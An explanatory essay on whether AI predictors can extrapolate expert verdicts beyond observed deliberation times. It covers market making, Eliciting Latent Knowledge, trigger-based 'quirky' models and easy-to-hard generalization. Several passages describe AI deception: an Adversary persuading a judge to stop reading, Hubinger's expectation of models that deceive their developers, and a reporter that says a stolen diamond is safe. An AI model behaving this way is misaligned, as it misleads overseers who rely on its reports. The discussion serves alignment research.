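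More data would help a little. If the developer uses different questions for each length of deliberation, it needs about 13,000 questions per length to show with reasonable confidence that the gains are shrinking at all. The 100-hour verdicts alone would require 1.3 million hours of panel time. Even that much data couldn't show which of the two exactly fitting curves is right, because they agree at all three recorded times.

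A predictor also has to give a verdict on each question, and a single verdict can reverse very late. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map. Mathematicians generally accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a mistake. A model trained on the first ten years of opinion about the proof would have had no sign that the verdict would reverse. To predict the reversal for the right reason, it would have had to find the mistake on its own. In cases like this, predicting the experts' eventual conclusion is at least as hard as doing the work they haven't done yet.

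### Fast guesses and slow judgments

Evans and colleagues tested whether a model could predict slow judgments from data made up mostly of fast ones. In the estimation task, participants decided which of two quantities was larger without looking anything up. Some comparisons took several steps, such as whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by Canada's area in square miles, is less than 328 million. Participants gave a first probability within seconds and could revise it twice over the next few minutes. They also judged political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with time limits of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments.

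The team then compared several methods of predicting the final probability each participant would state. The scores below are mean squared errors, so lower is better. In the "few slow judgments" condition, the team removed the slow judgment from 97% of the cases in the training data.

| Method | Estimation, all slow judgments | Estimation, few slow judgments | Political claims, all slow judgments | Political claims, few slow judgments |
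|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matching people with similar answers (singular value decomposition) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Knows the right answer and gives it with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

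The best method did clearly better than guessing 50% on the estimation puzzles but only slightly better on the political claims. Even on the puzzles, its error of 0.098 corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, for several reasons. The slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones, partly because participants didn't have to use all their time. Differences between people were hard to separate from noise, and the team couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn much from the wording. The regression ignored the wording and pooled other people's answers, so it would have no data on a question that nobody had answered.

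Better data of the same kind wouldn't have settled whether a model can predict beyond T. Every version of the training data included some slow judgments, and the test judgments were a random sample with the same time limits. The models therefore had to predict missing judgments at time limits already in the training data, which is easier than predicting judgments slower than any in it. Ought has published the data, so anyone could remove all the slow judgments from the training set and try to predict them from the faster ones.

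A current language model would probably know many of the answers, which would make the test less informative. It could do well by working out which answer was right and guessing how confident people would be, without having learned anything about how they deliberate. A new version of the test would need questions that are hard for the model too.

Evans and colleagues also suggest recording the individual steps people take. A model could then learn to predict what one more session adds to a panel's notes and repeat that prediction many times, much as amplification repeats small pieces of work. A hundred sessions of 100 hours each would add up to 10,000 hours of deliberation. But for the model to stay reliable, even the hundredth session would have to resemble those in the training data, and errors could accumulate. If each session has a 1% chance of introducing an error that is never corrected,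 only about 37% of predictions would avoid such an error through all hundred sessions.

### A market in what a person will conclude

*AI safety via market making*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, aims to predict what a person will believe once they stop changing their mind, however long that takes. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) calls the proposal's two models Market and Adversary. Suppose Market predicts that a woman will end up 30% confident in some claim. Adversary looks for the argument that would move her furthest from 30% and finds one that would take her to 70%. Given that argument, Market changes its prediction to 65%. Adversary then produces a rebuttal that would take her down to 45%, and this continues until Market's predictions settle, perhaps at 50%.

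The woman then reads all the arguments and gives her final answer. Training penalizes Market for each earlier prediction that differed from her final answer. If this works, Market eventually learns to predict 50% at the start, and the developer can discard Adversary.

Hubinger compares the scheme to a prediction market where a trader can influence the event. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. A trader who can raise the event's probability to 70% can buy shares, then raise the probability, and expect to gain 30 cents on each share. A stable price therefore suggests that nothing the trader could do would move the probability much. In market making, the event is what a person ends up believing, and the trader's actions are arguments.

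Stable predictions don't guarantee a good answer. The person might end up convinced by a wrong argument. Commenters pointed out that Adversary might also persuade the person to stop reading, which would make the predictions stable too.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of market making with language models in both roles and no human judge. They measured how much the market model's accuracy changed from the beginning of the exchange to the end. Qwen3 models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each of five sets of factual and ethical questions. Most of the average gains for the GPT and Llama families were under 3 points, and both families got slightly worse on questions about justice.

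These results suggest that exchanging arguments can help some models, but the team didn't train the market model to predict the end of an exchange. Their stopping rule was also loose. An exchange ended after ten predictions, or sooner if the last three were within 20 percentage points of one another. That rule would stop an exchange whose predictions had gone from 30% to 39% to 48%, even though they were still rising.

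### Rules that agree on every training question

In the discussion under *AI safety via market making*, Wei Dai asked what Market would do with a question that takes much longer to settle than anything in its training. He imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have since argued about it for more than three centuries, and Dai thinks they are still far from settling it.

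Dai pointed out that the answer depends on when training exchanges stop. If they always stop after a fixed number of rounds, Market learns to predict the person's opinion at that point. For a question like the one from 1690, that opinion might depend mostly on the person's background and psychology. A fixed cutoff would do less harm if people stayed uncertain until they had thought enough, but Dai doubted that most people could. The alternative is to continue until the predictions converge and discard questions that take too long. Dai asked whether Market would then generalize correctly to questions that take longer.

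Another example from the same discussion shows what could go wrong. Someone flips some coins, and a judge has to say how many came up heads. The judge can look at only one new coin per round and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 60% are heads, and Adversary reveals them at random. The judge's estimate starts at 500 and rises by an average of 0.1 per round, reaching the right answer of 600 only when all the coins are visible.

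Now suppose every training question has at most 50 coins. At least three rules would fit the training data almost perfectly.

| Rule that Market might learn | 50 coins, 30 heads | 1,000 coins, 600 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Report the judge's estimate after 100 rounds | 30 | 510 |
| Report the estimate once it stops changing | 30 | 600 |
| Report an average over random stopping times, 1,000 rounds on average (exponentially distributed) | 29.9 | 563 |

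The first two rules fit the training data equally well, and the third is off by only about a tenth of a coin. On the larger question, their answers differ by up to 90 coins. The coin questions at least have an equilibrium. When a panel never converges on a question, the instruction to report the equilibrium is undefined, but Market would still output an answer.

Hubinger replied that he intended training to continue until convergence. He couldn't say what Market would do with slower questions, because that depends on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows. He thought the best available approach was to ask which model is the simplest that fits the training data. He expected the answer to be a model that deceives its developers, or at least one they didn't intend. An overseer who inspected the model during training might be able to steer it away from that outcome.

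Dai asked how to classify a model that predicts the person's opinion after a fixed number of rounds, if that number exceeds every convergence time in training. Hubinger called this an inner alignment failure, meaning that the model's goal differs from the one training was meant to instill, though he found the distinction murky. He guessed that a fixed cutoff wouldn't be the simplest approach for a model that tried to report the human equilibrium. Such a model might instead average over exponentially distributed stopping times, as in the last row of the table. But he considered it more likely that scaled-up versions of existing methods would produce deception or some odd substitute goal.

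The question matters most when people must decide before they can reach their own answer. Dai's examples were deciding whether to support a new AI-based system of government and responding to a superintelligent AI that tries to extort most of humanity's resources. Hubinger would prefer to avoid irreversible decisions until people understand more, but admitted this may not be possible. He also defended market making mainly as a good target for training, and didn't claim to have solved how to get a model to pursue that target on new questions.

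### Reporting the facts or reporting the human

A model may also learn to report what is true, or at least what it has grounds to believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, examines how hard it is to tell such a model from one that reports what people would think. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

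The developers train the reporter on simple cases in which people can be sure what happened. The reporter could learn to translate what the AI has worked out into terms that people understand, becoming what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. Or it could become a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake that looks perfect on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

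The two give identical answers wherever people can check them, so training gives both the same score. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

With idealized verdicts, the developer wants the predictor to simulate humans, but under conditions that may never have occurred. The predictor could instead simulate the panel under its usual conditions. Only training cases where discussion changed the panel's verdict, such as the X-ray with the disputed heart, can reveal this error.

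Separating the idealized verdict from the truth requires a different kind of case, in which the panel is still wrong after deliberating and somebody knows it. Suppose a developer trains a model only on questions where the panel's 100-hour verdict is certainly right, then tests it on a question that the panel would need 10,000 hours to get right. A model that simulates the panel after 100 hours would give the wrong answer, while a model that reports the truth would give the right one, even on questions the panel could never settle. The second model would then exceed the idealized ceiling by failing to predict the panel. Premise 1 allows this because its limit is looser for a model that departs from its target.

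Ordinary training on expert verdicts discourages that kind of failure. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, a method that always gave the right answer with certainty predicted people's slow judgments much worse than always guessing 50%, partly because people hedge. If someone gives a true statement a 60% chance, a prediction of 100% is off by 40 points, even though the person is leaning the right way. The team also tried a method that used the right answer to predict the probability people typically assign to true or false statements. It scored 0.111 on the puzzles and 0.112 on the political claims. A model trained on this score would therefore do best by learning both what is true and how people respond to it.

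A model that has learned to output human mistakes may still contain the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They applied simple classifiers to the models' internal activity, especially in the middle layers, and could usually recover the correct answer when the output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the errors and knew the answers. An error that experts share might be harder to find because no cue like "Bob" would accompany it.

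### Informed opinion by regression

Political scientists have a simpler way to estimate what people would conclude under better conditions. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels asked how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been "fully informed". Interviewers had rated each respondent on a five-point scale for how well informed they seemed. He used regression to estimate how information affected the votes of people with similar social and demographic characteristics, then calculated how everyone would have voted if highly informed.

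Suppose 40% of retired teachers with the lowest rating support a candidate, and support rises by five points with each step in rating, reaching 60% among those with the highest. A simple version of the method then gives every retired teacher a 60% chance of supporting the candidate.

Bartels summarizes the result in *The Irrational Electorate* (The Wilson Quarterly), writing that voters' actual choices fell about halfway between those of a fully informed electorate and those of people who had flipped coins. Scott Althaus later applied a similar method to policy opinions and found that the public can look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if people knew more.

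The method works without extrapolation because the well-informed people exist, and "fully informed" means only about as informed as the best-informed respondents. Extending the line for the retired teachers to an imaginary rating of 15 would predict that 110% of them support the candidate. A curve that stays below 100% would avoid that impossible figure but would be just as much of a guess.

Even within the observed range, well-informed people may differ from others in ways that the survey didn't measure. Similarly, the cases that a panel spends longer on could differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. Doctors probably spend longer on unclear scans, so a regression on their ordinary records might make longer deliberation appear to reduce their accuracy. To measure the effect of deliberation time, a developer should assign time limits at random.

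### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer might hope that a model trained on questions experts can settle quickly will also give good answers to questions they can't. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. Like weak-to-strong generalization, it relies on the model already having some of the ability it needs. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

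Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker effects. They measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance when the two are equal and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The team divided each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine.

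Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions, and it helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, some models did worse than before training. On one broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on slightly harder questions, but its performance quickly degraded on the harder half. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, so the largest models might generalize better.

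The study also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, mostly had little to do with what was difficult for the models. The time a panel needs is therefore an unreliable guide to where a predictor of idealized verdicts will start to fail. A model might find a question easy even though it takes the panel 10,000 hours of tedious work, or find one very hard that looks quick to the experts.

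*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a more hopeful example. The researchers chose a task at which language models are much better than people. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a method that used no human labels reached 80%, matching training on correct answers. The method searches for answers that the model rates as fitting together well. It failed when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. An idealized verdict may depend on similarly arbitrary features, such as which panel deliberates and under what rules.

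Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches under less favorable conditions. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a simple classifier of a model's internal activity on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material. They also tested several methods that use no labels. When they added a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

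Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to math problems with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the values, but every method they tested was about as confident about the politics as about the math. A predictor with the same weakness would give firm verdicts on questions that no panel could settle. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no answers to check against. They tested only some of the available methods and acknowledge that mixing math with politics is unrealistic.

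### Tests with the longest deliberations held out

Developers can't observe a 10,000-hour verdict, but they can test a predictor on the longest verdicts they do have by withholding them from training. Suppose panels judge 300 questions after 1, 10 and 100 hours of deliberation. The developer trains a predictor on the 1-hour and 10-hour verdicts, then has it predict the 100-hour ones.

Overall agreement can be misleading here. If the panels change their minds on only 30 of the 300 questions between 10 and 100 hours, a model that repeats the 10-hour verdict is right on the other 270 without having learned anything about longer deliberation. The developer should therefore count how many of the 30 changes the model predicted, and how many of the 270 stable verdicts it wrongly predicted would change.

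To find out whether a predictor has learned to stop at a fixed point, the developer can train it on questions that settled within ten rounds and test it on questions that took fifty. Panels of language models make this easy, since they can run for thousands of rounds. Success would show that the method can work in at least one setting, but it might not carry over to people, who change their minds less readily than the models did in the experiments on group discussion. The test should also include questions that never settled, to see whether the predictor becomes less confident on them.

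Questions with known answers can show whether the model is reporting the experts' opinion or the facts. For example, on the A/B tests that most practitioners misjudged, a model is simulating the practitioners if it repeats their majority verdict instead of matching the real outcomes. The developer could choose questions that a panel still got wrong after a long discussion, and hide both the verdicts and the answers during training.

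Some historical deliberations lasted much longer. A developer could train a model only on texts from before 1890 and ask what mathematicians would eventually think of Kempe's proof. Heawood needed no new observations to find the mistake, so this would mainly test whether the model can predict the results of further thought. Continental drift would be a less pure test, because the model would have to predict discoveries as well as arguments. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal until the 1960s, when new evidence from the seafloor persuaded many of them. An ordinary language model would be unsuitable for either test because its training data includes both outcomes.

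If a predictor passes its test at 100 hours of deliberation, the developer has some reason to trust it at 200 hours and much less at 10,000. The developer can extend the tested range by recording its predictions of the panels' 1,000-hour verdicts on all 300 questions, then choosing five questions at random and paying the panels to continue deliberating on them. Five questions are too few to measure accuracy well, but if the predictor gets four of them wrong, the developer has good reason not to trust its other 295 predictions.
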